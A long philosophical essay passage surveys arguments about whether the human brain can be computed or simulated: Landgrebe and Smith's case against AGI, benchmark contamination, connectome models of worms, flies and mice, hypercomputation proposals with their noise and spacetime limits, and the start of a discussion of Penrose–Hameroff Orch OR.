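The motions of planets and asteroids are chaotic too, and nobody can solve their equations exactly in the general case. But the list of bodies stays the same, and their masses, positions and velocities are nearly all that matters, so NASA can approximate their paths well enough to land a spacecraft on an asteroid. A brain grows new connections, its proteins acquire new functions, and food, drugs and conversation keep changing it, so equations that fitted it last year might not fit it now.

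The book also has a shorter argument, that any model a computer can run is a logic system and so can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. He is right, since a flat map can represent a mountain.

Rapaport (2023) points out another problem in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Landgrebe and Smith's book describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable use in technology, so a complex system is unpredictable almost by definition. If so, calling the brain complex assumes what they need to prove. The seven features avoid this circularity, but then Landgrebe and Smith need a further argument to show that a system with all seven can't be usefully modelled.

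### A gamble with two averages

Landgrebe and Smith base most of that further argument on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, one individual's average over a long time equals the average across many individuals. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6.

The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so a player's expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, so her typical factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

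Suppose four players start with $100 each, and after two rounds each of the four possible results has happened once, leaving them with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few very lucky players account for the high average, and only about 14% of players are ahead.

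Landgrebe and Smith see the same danger in machine learning. A learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on past examples. In theory, it can be relied on to do well on new cases only if they come from the same probability distribution as those examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing cases from outside that distribution, so nobody can collect an adequate sample of human intelligence.

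This argument conflates non-ergodicity with the more serious difficulty of a distribution that keeps changing. In the gamble, the average is a poor guide to what will happen to a typical player, but the odds never change. A program of a few lines can simulate the gamble any number of times and get both averages right, so non-ergodicity doesn't prevent simulation. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. They still need to show that human life changes in ways that no learner could detect, and ergodic theory doesn't show that.

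### Their objections to Deutsch's argument

According to David Deutsch's principle, a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This seems to guarantee that a computer could simulate a brain, but Landgrebe and Smith make three objections.

They point out that the principle is a conjecture, as Deutsch himself accepts. They add that modern physics gives it little support, because physicists have accurate models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. This argument gives a reason to doubt the principle, but no example of a physical system that violates it.

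They also object that to simulate a brain from quantum theory, a programmer would need its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how its quantum state changes, and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. The programmer would also need to include the surroundings, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has any of this or knows how to measure it. This is a very good reply to Deutsch's argument, because his principle implies that a suitable program exists but gives no way to find it.

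But it isn't clear that a model of the brain needs to include every particle. A glass of water contains around 10²⁵ molecules, and an engineer whom Rapaport quotes says that people model its flow by first asking how much accuracy the job requires. They know which details of water they can ignore, but mostly don't know this for brains. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence needs the whole system, because a disease or drug that disturbs part of the brain's working can badly disturb thought. That shows that some details matter a great deal, but not that they all do, since people lose neurons throughout adult life without losing the ability to think.

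Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but a person can't predict one either. A simulation that handled surprises as well as the original brain would already be as intelligent.

### A typical person or a particular one

A simulation of a brain, like a climate model, only has to be typical of what it represents. Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, uses this point against Landgrebe and Smith. A model of Simon might fail to predict his choice in a hard decision when he has little information. It would then be a poor copy of him but could still be a good example of a human-level intelligence.

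The same limit applies to artificial neural networks. A copy of a network with one slightly stronger connection may make a few important decisions differently and end up behaving quite unlike the original, so predicting a network's behavior can require knowing its exact settings. Failure to predict an individual therefore doesn't distinguish brains from computers.

Simon goes further and argues that a machine need not think in a distinctively human way. He compares such a machine to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that could not reproduce the small irregularities of a human drummer. People still made music with it, and it would be odd to say that only a perfect imitation of a drummer counts as music. The comparison works if intelligence is a broad category that includes unfamiliar examples. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to upload her own mind, because she presumably cares whether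 the copy makes the choices she would.

Landgrebe and Smith might answer that humans handle complex surroundings in a way that no model can. Simon examines this as an argument that brains are not computers, because people cope with complex systems and a computer could do so only by modelling them adequately. He replies that people do not cope very well. They cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. They lose money on shares and alienate friends by accident. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb, a computer can use those too.

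Landgrebe and Smith deny that they argued in this form. But they still write in their 2026 paper that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is intelligence. If a physical brain can do this without an adequate model of the world, it is hard to see why a machine would need one.

### Unknown mathematics and impossible mathematics

People often build things they can't fully model, as Jenkin did with his governor and as researchers do when they train neurons in dishes. But in a passage Rapaport quotes, the book says that software emulation of the human neurocognitive system is the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence.

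Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are evidence against this view. Their makers trained networks to predict text, without writing equations for a brain, and the networks acquired abilities that nobody had programmed. Landgrebe and Smith regard these systems as partial models, good at regular patterns such as syntax. They may be right that the systems lack something people have, but the lack of a brain equation can't be the reason, since the systems didn't need one for the abilities they already have.

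Defenders of neural networks sometimes cite a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem establishes only that suitable settings exist, not that training will find them. They add that it applies to one fixed function, while the right response to the world keeps changing. They are right about the theorem, but a brain also develops from inherited features that suited past environments and learns from limited experience. If nothing that learns from the past could handle novelty, people couldn't either.

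The word "impossible" is also ambiguous. Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, distinguishes between nobody knowing how to model complex systems and there being no way to do it. The halting problem proof establishes the second kind of impossibility, and he finds no such proof in the book. The book surveys existing methods, concludes that they fail, and cites eminent physicists who thought that no better ones would come. He remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, which their descendants invented.

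Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would need a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. No one can prove that such a revolution won't happen.

### Whether benchmarks show general intelligence

Critics of Landgrebe and Smith also point to what AI systems can do, which they usually measure with benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their paper showing that high scores prove little.

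Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real faults in open-source software. Leading systems scored near 80% on it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, presumably because the solutions were online when the companies collected their training data.

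Memorised answers inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct work lower it. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the staff picked problems that a model had trouble with.

Landgrebe and Smith then turn to SWE-bench Pro, whose designers tried to keep its problems out of training data. When it came out in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. The paper acknowledges that the new tasks were also longer and harder. Developers have since reported scores above 50%.

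Other tests have weaknesses too. When researchers hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could guess them, which suggests that the questions were in their training data. Models that grade other models tend to favour long answers and answers with citations, whether or not they are correct. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. Landgrebe and Smith see this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

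Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with fresh, hidden material will show that machines can't deal with sequences of symbols that were absent from their training, though they don't claim that bad benchmarks prove their thesis. By 2026, AI systems had proved new results in research mathematics. This is evidence against the prediction, because a proof that nobody had found could not have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is as close to a logic system as any human activity gets, but this would narrow their prediction to open-ended situations such as looking after children or calming an angry crowd.

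### The cost of using a different material

Even a correct program for a brain might require too many resources to run. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that this is likely, setting aside the question of what is computable in principle.

She calls a system's abilities "practically medium independent" if some formal description of the system accounts for everything the system is known to do and people could feasibly implement that description in a fundamentally different material. The abilities of ordinary digital computers qualify. An artificial neural network modelled on part of a brain is feasible to implement, but it leaves out most of what the original can do because it represents electrical signals and ignores chemical ones. A description of every relevant molecule might account for all the abilities, but she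 thinks running it would not be feasible.

Chirimuuta bases her expectation on evolution. Suppose that someone signals with one arm. Each position carries one bit if the arm can only be up or down, but four bits if an observer can tell 16 angles apart. The second code conveys more by using what arms in particular can do, so it is harder to transfer to a lamp or a flag.

Neurons are costly to build and run, so natural selection favoured ways to signal cheaply. On her account, the cheapest way was to exploit whatever properties cells already had, such as the shapes of their proteins and the reactions between nearby molecules. A design that worked equally well in silicon would leave those properties unused. It would also have to spend energy to keep them from interfering, much as a computer runs fans to keep heat from disturbing its circuits. Chirimuuta quotes an estimate that a brain runs on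 about 17 watts and a large computing cluster on about 2 megawatts, more than 100,000 times as much. (The cluster is not doing a brain's work, so the comparison is a loose one.)

This explains well why brains use so little power. It is less convincing as a forecast of the resources an imitation would need. An engineer who knew what a chemical signal did for the cell might get the same effect without simulating the molecules. A brain also has to keep working through fevers, missed meals and the slow replacement of its proteins, so it can't be sensitive to every detail of its chemistry. Chirimuuta acknowledges that somebody still has to estimate the resources required. They might exceed only today's supply of electricity, which could grow, or they might be on a cosmic scale.

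Her conclusion also applies only to human-like intelligence, including consciousness and understanding. She allows that artificial networks may already process information in an alien way that people might want to call intelligence. She thinks synthetic biology is the only feasible path to the human kind. Chalmers could accept that, since he never insisted on a conventional computer.

### From wiring diagrams to working models

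How much detail a model needs is partly an experimental question, and researchers have begun to answer it by mapping nervous systems and simulating the maps. Some early claims went far beyond the evidence. In 2009 IBM researchers announced a "cat-scale" brain simulation, and press reports credited it with a cat's brainpower. The New Atlantis objected that the simulation treated the neuron as the basic unit and represented only its electrical pulses, and that the researchers gave no reason to think the omitted details were unimportant. The researchers could have simulated more neurons by simplifying them still further, and called the result "human-scale".

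The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete diagram of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has turned the diagram into a simulation that reproduces the worm's full range of behaviour. The images used to make the diagram show where neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not whether it excites or inhibits. They also don't show the signalling molecules that drift between neurons with no direct connection. In work published in 2023, researchers stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded the others. The responses often differed from what the wiring suggested.

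The worm example supports Landgrebe and Smith's complaint about missing numbers and Chirimuuta's point about chemistry. But the 2023 experiment measured some of what was missing.

Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024 a large consortium published the wiring diagram of an entire adult fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Another team built a model of the whole brain from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and based the rest of the model on the wiring diagram and on predictions of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing cells, the simulation correctly identified neurons that real flies need to start feeding. About 90% of the predictions that the team could test agreed with experiments.

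That result is remarkable for such crude neurons, although feeding and grooming are fairly simple behaviours. The model neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the model doesn't learn. It is a published and tested account of some of the fly's circuits, but it falls well short of emulating a fly.

A second fly model, also from 2024, bears more directly on the claim that nobody can obtain the parameter values. Its makers fixed the wiring of the fly's motion-vision system according to the map, left the unknown connection strengths and time constants open, and trained the network to detect movement in videos. The training filled in values that nobody had measured, and many of the model's neurons then responded much like the real ones biologists had studied. Other values might have worked as well, so the method doesn't guarantee the true ones, but it shows that modellers can sometimes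 get useful parameters without measuring each one in a living animal.

Maps of mammal brains still cover only small pieces. In 2025 a consortium published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with some 200,000 cells and more than 500 million connections. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that sample. Researchers on the project also trained a neural network on recordings from mice watching videos, and it predicted how neurons would respond to kinds of images that were not in its training data. The consortium had to record the mouse's neurons before mapping them, because slicing the tissue for the microscope destroys it.

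## Whether physical processes can compute the uncomputable

The models of worms, flies and mice all run on ordinary computers. If a model fails because somebody left out a chemical or mismeasured a connection, better data can repair it, but no program can reproduce what neurons do if they use an uncomputable process. So it matters whether physics allows such processes, and researchers have proposed several.

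### Networks with infinitely precise weights

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied networks of simple artificial neurons that feed their outputs back to one another. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Its output rises with the total but stays between 0 and 1. What a network can compute depends on what kind of numbers its weights are, as *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) sets out:

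| Weights | What the network can match |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | a finite automaton |
| Fractions | a Turing machine |
| Any real numbers | more than a Turing machine |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. It can't check whether a row of 0s and 1s has equally many of each if the row can be any length, because the count it must keep may exceed its number of states.

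Real-valued weights get their extra power from what they can store. In *Hypercomputation*, Ord describes a number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone with this number could tell whether a program halts by looking up a digit. A network could store all the digits in one weight and read them with simple arithmetic.

One method is to store the sequence as a base-4 fraction *x*, with the digit 3 for each 1 and the digit 1 for each 0. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 + 3/256, or 0.87109375. One neuron reads the next term of the sequence by computing 4*x* − 2, with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. Another removes that term by replacing *x* with 4*x* − 3 if the term was 1 and with 4*x* − 1 if it was 0.

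| Stored number *x* | 4*x* − 2 | Digit read | New *x* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87109375 | 1.484375 | 1 | 0.484375 |
| 0.484375 | −0.0625 | 0 | 0.9375 |
| 0.9375 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These four digits fit into an ordinary fraction. A network whose weight held Ord's infinite sequence could continue in the same way until it reached the answer to any halting question.

Fractional weights can't make a neural network more powerful than a Turing machine. A fraction is a ratio of two whole numbers, so a Turing machine can write both on its tape and do all of the network's arithmetic exactly. A weight equal to π doesn't help either, because a program can print its digits. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) reports that researchers have graded the networks by the Kolmogorov complexity of their weights, which is roughly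 the length of the shortest program that prints a weight's digits. The higher this complexity, the more the network can compute.

With the right weight and enough time, a network could compute any function. There are 2ⁿ questions of *n* binary digits, so 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers cover them all, and a single weight can hold these answers for every *n*. The network is then an infinitely long lookup table with a device for reading it. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) classes this kind of computation as "non-uniform", which means it works as if someone had supplied separate help for each length of question.

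Each step in reading the table multiplies any error by four, so the weight must be accurate to about one part in 10⁶⁰ to get the 100th digit right. If the weight is off by one part in a thousand, only about the first four digits are reliable.

Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017), in *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, argue that no physical quantity is known to have endless digits. Physicists describe the world with real numbers, but biologists also use them to describe animal populations without concluding that there could be 40.7 rabbits. They add that even if some quantity did have endless digits, there is strong evidence that the time needed to read each further digit grows exponentially.

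Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann later proved that a network gets the same extra power if its weights change over time, even if every weight is always a fraction. This sounds more like a brain, whose connections change as it learns. But Broersma and colleagues point out that the network neither works out these changes itself nor gets them from feedback with its surroundings. Someone has to supply them as a list of more and more precise fractions. The list gives extra power only if it is uncomputable.

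### What noise does to these networks

Real neurons are noisy, and noise removes the advantage of exact weights. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen considered systems with any finite number of parts whose values stay within a limited range. After each step, noise shifts the values at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly. The system has to answer yes-or-no questions correctly more than half the time, by some fixed margin. They proved that such a system can do only what a finite automaton can do, no matter how small the noise is, how exact the weights are or how long it runs.

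Roughly, this is because noise turns each exact state into a probability distribution. Two very close states produce almost the same distribution, so the system can't reliably tell them apart later. Only finitely many distributions differ enough to matter, and each acts like one state of a finite automaton. This holds even if the weights are uncomputable. They may affect the automaton's table, but the table is finite, so a Turing machine can follow it.

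A network can still simulate any given finite automaton if the noise never shifts a value by more than some sufficiently small amount. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, studied Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, so large shifts are very rare but always possible. They proved that a network with this noise can't tell whether a string of 0s and 1s began with a 0, because when the string is long, the network's answer can depend only on the last few symbols.

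In effect, at each step there is some chance that the noise erases everything the network remembers. Suppose the chance is 1%. The probability that any trace of an early symbol survives 69 more steps is then 0.99⁶⁹, just under a half. A network that is right three times in four has to answer "yes" at least 50 percentage points more often when that is the correct answer than when it isn't. So this network can't reliably answer any question that depends on symbols more than 69 steps back. If the chance of erasure is one in a billion, the limit is about 700 million steps.

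Maass and Orponen also apply their theorem to networks of noisy spiking neurons. They describe the state of such a network by when each neuron fired during a recent period, and for biological neurons they suggest a period of 30 milliseconds and at most 15 spikes. If a brain fits this description, infinitely precise connection strengths would not let it compute anything a Turing machine cannot, because the noise would hide all but their first few digits.

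The theorems don't show that brains are weaker than laptops, because a laptop also has limited memory and noisy transistors and is, strictly speaking, no more than a finite automaton. But a laptop has so many states, and makes errors so rarely, that this limit seldom matters. The same may be true of a brain, especially when the person has paper to write on.

Someone who believes the brain is uncomputable could still object that the theorems assume truly random noise. Penrose expects uncomputable laws to govern the collapse of quantum states, which is random in present theory, so the theorems don't apply to his proposal.

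### A wave that becomes uncomputable

Copeland and Shagrir note that, under the known laws of physics, computable starting conditions mostly lead to computable results. They discuss a famous exception that Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published in 1981. It involves the ordinary wave equation, which describes sound, among other things.

Suppose a disturbance in three-dimensional space is the same in every direction from a central point and is at rest when it starts. Let *f*(*r*) be its height at distance *r* from the centre, and let the wave travel one unit of distance per unit of time. The height at the centre at time *t* is then

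*f*(*t*) + *t* *f*′(*t*)

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. At time 1 this is *f*(1) + *f*′(1), so the result depends on the starting slope as well as the starting height. The following construction produces a disturbance whose height is computable everywhere but whose slope at distance 1 is not.

1. Run all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and list them as they halt. Call the *n*th program to halt number *a*(*n*).
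2. For each *n*, add a ripple to *f* whose slope at distance 1 is 2^(−*a*(*n*)) but whose height is never more than 2^(−*n*).
3. A computer can calculate the height of *f* to any accuracy, because the ripples after the *n*th add at most 2^(−*n*) between them.
4. The slope at distance 1 is the sum of all the numbers 2^(−*a*(*n*)). In binary, this has a 1 in the place of every program that halts and a 0 everywhere else. It is the number Ord describes, so no program can compute it.
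5. At time 1 the ripples meet at the centre. The height there is a computable number plus an uncomputable one, so it is uncomputable.

Copeland and Shagrir report two objections from the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky: such a complicated starting wave is unlikely to arise in nature, and physicists can measure only a few decimal digits. The construction also needs ever finer ripples. If the first is up to half a metre high, the thirtieth is less than a nanometre high, and at about that scale air and water can't be treated as smooth substances because they are made of molecules. Pitowsky still thought the example showed that physical processes don't necessarily preserve computability.

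In 2002 Klaus Weihrauch and Ning Zhong proved that a Turing machine can compute how the wave develops if it is given good enough approximations to the starting wave's slope as well as its height. In the example above, no program can supply those approximations. The uncomputable number that the wave carries to the centre is already present in the starting slope. This seems to answer anyone who hopes to build a wave computer, since whoever made the starting wave would have to get its uncomputable slope exactly right.

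### Computers in unusual spacetimes

Other proposals don't need an uncomputable starting point. In general relativity, time can pass at very different rates for different travellers. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, one traveller can live forever while another, after a finite time, reaches a point whose past contains all of that endless life.

Copeland and Shagrir describe how to use this to solve the halting problem. An observer sends a program to a computer that has endless time, and the computer sends back a signal if the program stops. If no signal arrives within, say, an hour, she knows the program never stops. Unlike the accelerating Turing machine, this computer never has to speed up.

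István Németi and his colleagues have worked out a version that uses a huge, slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside the black hole while the observer falls through the outer horizon toward an inner one, receiving signals from the computer's entire future on the way. They have suggested that people might one day build such a device. John Earman and John Norton objected in 1993 that the signals could gain enough energy to destroy the observer. The computer might also need unlimited memory, and so unlimited matter and energy. Németi's group has proposed solutions to both problems, but these solutions remain controversial.

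Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects defeat these schemes. Their simplest case involves no black hole. An observer who accelerates ages less than a computer that coasts between the same starting and finishing points, so the computer gets extra time to work. But according to quantum theory, an accelerating observer finds that empty space is warm, and the temperature rises with the acceleration. If she can survive temperatures up to *T*, and the trip takes time *τ* by her own clock, then the factor α by which she gains computing time obeys

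ln α ≤ π*Tτ*

in units where the speed of light and the basic constants of quantum theory and heat equal 1.

At room temperature, this limit would allow a factor of more than *e* to the power of 100 trillion after one second, for an observer who could withstand an acceleration of nearly 10²² times Earth's gravity. But the factor is always finite, and no finite factor solves the halting problem, because however long the computer runs, some program that hasn't stopped yet will stop later.

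A black hole slowly evaporates, so it can't by itself give a computer infinite time. Engineers could keep it from evaporating by surrounding it with radiation at its own temperature. But the computer would be exposed to that radiation too, and over infinite time a particle energetic enough to destroy it would almost certainly hit it. Borsten and Kim also argue that an observer who tried to cross the inner horizon would burn up.

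Their treatment of the black hole depends partly on unproved conjectures about quantum gravity. They also exclude observers who consist purely of information and travel as light. Their argument therefore makes spacetime computers look very unlikely but does not rule them all out. This dispute hardly matters for the question about brains, because no part of a brain has endless time to compute an answer for the rest of it.

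### Undecidable questions about physical systems

Physicists have also found many questions about physical systems that no algorithm can answer in every case. These results do not show that nature hypercomputes, although they are sometimes taken as evidence that it does, because a system need not compute the answers to questions about it.

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore described an idealised particle whose path, as it bounces between flat and curved mirrors, imitates a universal Turing machine. No algorithm can determine, for every starting position, whether the particle will ever enter the region that stands for halting. But a computer can calculate each bounce from the one before, so someone watching the particle learns no more than someone running the program. If the particle hasn't reached the region yet, both can only keep waiting. A hypercomputer would have to give the answer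 after a finite time in every case.

A result by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf comes closer to ordinary physics. A material's spectral gap is the difference, if there is one, between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. In 2015 the three outlined a proof that no algorithm can determine, for every description of how neighbouring atoms interact, whether the material has a gap.

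A physicist could not solve the halting problem by making the right material and measuring it, because the proof concerns an infinite sheet of atoms. A finite sheet may appear to have no gap until it reaches a certain size, and no algorithm can compute that size in general. Measuring a smaller sample would be misleading, and nobody could know whether a given sample was large enough. A computer could in principle calculate the energies of any particular finite sample.

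In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues draw a much larger conclusion from these results. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language would be unprovable within it. They conclude that a complete account of nature needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent by adding a collection of truths that no program could list. They also conclude that the universe can't be a simulation, because a simulation runs an algorithm.

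The conclusion doesn't follow, because a computer can simulate a system's behaviour without proving every truth about it, as with Moore's particle. If the laws of physics were like this, some questions about the universe would be unanswerable, but a big enough computer could still simulate it.

The details have problems too. Faizal and colleagues say that Gödel's unprovable statements correspond to facts such as the exact state of a black hole, but they don't derive any such fact from the theorem. They also cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem to claim that a formal system can't settle any statement above a certain complexity, but the theorem only limits which statements *about* complexity a system can prove. For example, the statement that some random million-digit number equals itself is extremely complex but trivial to prove. To show that people can grasp truths beyond all algorithms, they rely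 on Lucas and Penrose, whose arguments require mathematicians to be certain of their own soundness.

### Davis's criticism

Faizal and colleagues add a collection of unlistable truths to physics, and this collection is uncomputable because they define it that way. Martin Davis, who formulated the halting problem, had long complained that hypercomputation assumes uncomputability in this way. He said it was no surprise that Siegelmann's networks produce uncomputable results when given uncomputable numbers. Nayebi (2012), in *Practical Intractability*, finds the same pattern in many other models. He writes that they depend on the "trivial insight" that if a physical process generated an uncomputable function, people could use it to compute one.

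The criticism is right about the networks, whose weights contain the uncomputable information, and about the wave, whose starting slope contains it. It also applies to oracle machines if anyone offers them as a design rather than a definition. It doesn't apply to spacetime computers, which start from ordinary programs and get their power from endless time. According to Nayebi, critics of such machines usually object either that a machine can't exist if it relies on something infinite, or that nobody has explained how to build it. He considers the second objection weaker, because it shows only that the machine is unlikely to exist soon.

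If the connections between neurons had exact real strengths, as in Siegelmann's networks, nearly all of those strengths would be uncomputable by chance, because almost all real numbers are. But their digits would be random, and random digits are no more help with the halting problem than coin tosses. A useful weight needs infinitely many particular digits. Genes and a lifetime of experience contain only a finite amount of information, so they couldn't specify those digits one by one, and a law of nature would have to produce them.

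Ord thinks people have dismissed this kind of possibility too quickly. He argues that although clever people have failed to design a hypercomputer, this is poor evidence that nobody can. He compares the subject to non-Euclidean geometry, which many mathematicians regarded as fanciful until Einstein used it to describe gravity. The comparison is fair, but people changed their minds about geometry because of a physical theory that made successful predictions, and hypercomputation has no such theory yet.

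### How anyone could tell

Davis, quoted in Cooper's *Definability as Hypercomputational Effect* (2009), says such a theory would be "impossible to verify because of the inherent limitations of physical measurement". Cooper allows that Davis may be right, but hopes that a better understanding of physical processes will change that.

Communications of the ACM's *Hypercomputation* describes a hypothetical recording of all of a person's inputs and outputs over a lifetime. If the senses deliver 10 million bits a second for 80 years, the input comes to about 3,000 terabytes. The recording is finite, so Maudlin's objection to Penrose applies. Some program could reproduce every response in it, so the recording can't prove that the brain hypercomputes.

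A program written after the results are known predicts nothing, though, so a fairer test would use new questions. Suppose an inventor claims that a sealed box solves the halting problem. Running programs could expose some of the box's mistakes, as in the test that Deutsch suggested. But running a program for any length of time cannot confirm that it never halts, so testers would also need proofs.

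Even a long run of correct answers to halting questions could come from an ordinary computer. Suppose a computer is given a million programs and the number of them that halt. It can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest will never halt. That number takes only 20 binary digits to write, so a short program supplied with those digits can answer all million questions correctly.

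That program would be useless in practice, because it has to wait for the slowest program that halts. No computer could run long enough for the six-state machine that Kropitz found to halt. If the box gave its answers within seconds, it could not be working this way. It might contain stored answers, but somebody would have had to find them first.

Speed and novelty could therefore provide evidence. Testers would choose the questions after the inventor had sealed the box. The box would have to keep giving correct answers as the questions got harder, and mathematicians would later have to confirm many of the answers by proof. The case would be stronger if physicists had a theory that explained the box and had passed unrelated tests, and if removing one component destroyed the box's special ability but left its ordinary computing intact. None of this would be proof, but physicists accept other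 theories on the same kind of evidence.

The same standards could apply to brains, but so far brains don't meet them. People find halting questions harder as the programs get more complicated, and no one who has tried has been able to determine whether the six-state machine Antihydra halts. No one has found a part of the brain whose loss removes an uncomputable ability and nothing else.

Some existing hardware is called "super-Turing", but the term has more than one meaning. Broersma and colleagues, who warn that other writers use it inconsistently, apply it to machines that solve problems with exponentially fewer resources than a Turing machine. Quantum computers probably meet that definition for some tasks, though they compute only computable functions. In 2025 a group of engineers described a circuit of "synaptic resistors" as part of a "Super-Turing" system because it could learn and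 act at the same time, in the same components. That may save a great deal of energy, but an ordinary computer can also learn while it acts, by switching rapidly between the two.

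## Quantum collapse in neurons as the non-computable ingredient

Penrose concluded from Gödel's theorem that the brain must contain an uncomputable process. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff then proposed that this process might take place in microtubules, hollow protein tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of the scaffolding inside neurons and many other cells. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction or Orch OR, gravity makes quantum states in huge numbers of microtubules collapse together, and each collapse is a moment of consciousness.

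### From superposition to a moment of consciousness

A quantum particle can be in a superposition of two places at once. In standard quantum theory, a superposition changes smoothly and deterministically until someone measures it. It then collapses to one of the possibilities, and the theory gives only the probability of each. Physicists have never agreed on what makes measurements special, or on whether collapse is a real event.

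Penrose thinks it is real and that gravity causes it. A mass bends the space and time around it, so a mass in two places would bend them in two ways at once. He argues that this state is unstable and lasts, on average, for about

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, or 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If these are the same object in two positions, E is the energy it would take to pull one copy out of the other against their gravity. More mass makes E larger and the collapse quicker. The physicist Lajos Diósi had reached a similar formula earlier.

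In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose (2014) apply the formula to carbon nuclei in two places about a nucleus's width apart. For one nucleus, they estimate E as Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius, which they put at 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. This comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so a single nucleus would stay in superposition for some 300,000 years. Collapse after 25 milliseconds requires an E of 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules, which takes about 400 trillion nuclei in one joint superposition.

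They chose 25 milliseconds because electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles a second often accompany consciousness. By their estimate, 20 billion molecules of tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, would be enough. A neuron contains about a billion, so if one in a thousand of these took part, each conscious moment would involve 20,000 neurons.

In the theory, electrons in each tubulin molecule can be in either of two arrangements, or both at once. Signals from other neurons create a superposition across many molecules. This superposition evolves as it would in a quantum computer and spreads to neighbouring neurons. When it collapses, the resulting arrangements influence which neurons fire.

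An energy of 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules is about a trillionth of the typical heat energy of one molecule at body temperature, and critics have asked how anything so weak could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E only determines how long the superposition lasts and doesn't push anything. This answer is consistent, but it doesn't explain what determines which alternative occurs. In standard quantum theory, the outcome is random. Penrose suggests that a law still unknown to physics determines the outcome, and that this law is neither random nor computable. He adds that the superposition has to be isolated, because random influences from its surroundings would hide the law's effect.

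### Five separate claims

The theory needs all of the following to be true:

1. Quantum superpositions last long enough in neurons.
2. They affect when neurons fire.
3. Gravity makes them collapse after about ħ/E.
4. The outcome of the collapse is neither random nor computable.
5. Evolution put these collapses to use.

Quantum collapse would make the brain a non-Turing system only if the outcomes of collapse were non-computable, and evidence for long-lasting superpositions doesn't support that claim. Even if every neuron contained a quantum computer, a Turing machine with a source of random numbers could still simulate it, however slowly.

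Even proof that gravity causes collapse wouldn't show that collapse is non-computable. In Diósi's version of the theory, collapse follows an equation with random outcomes, which a program could simulate.

### How long a superposition lasts in a brain

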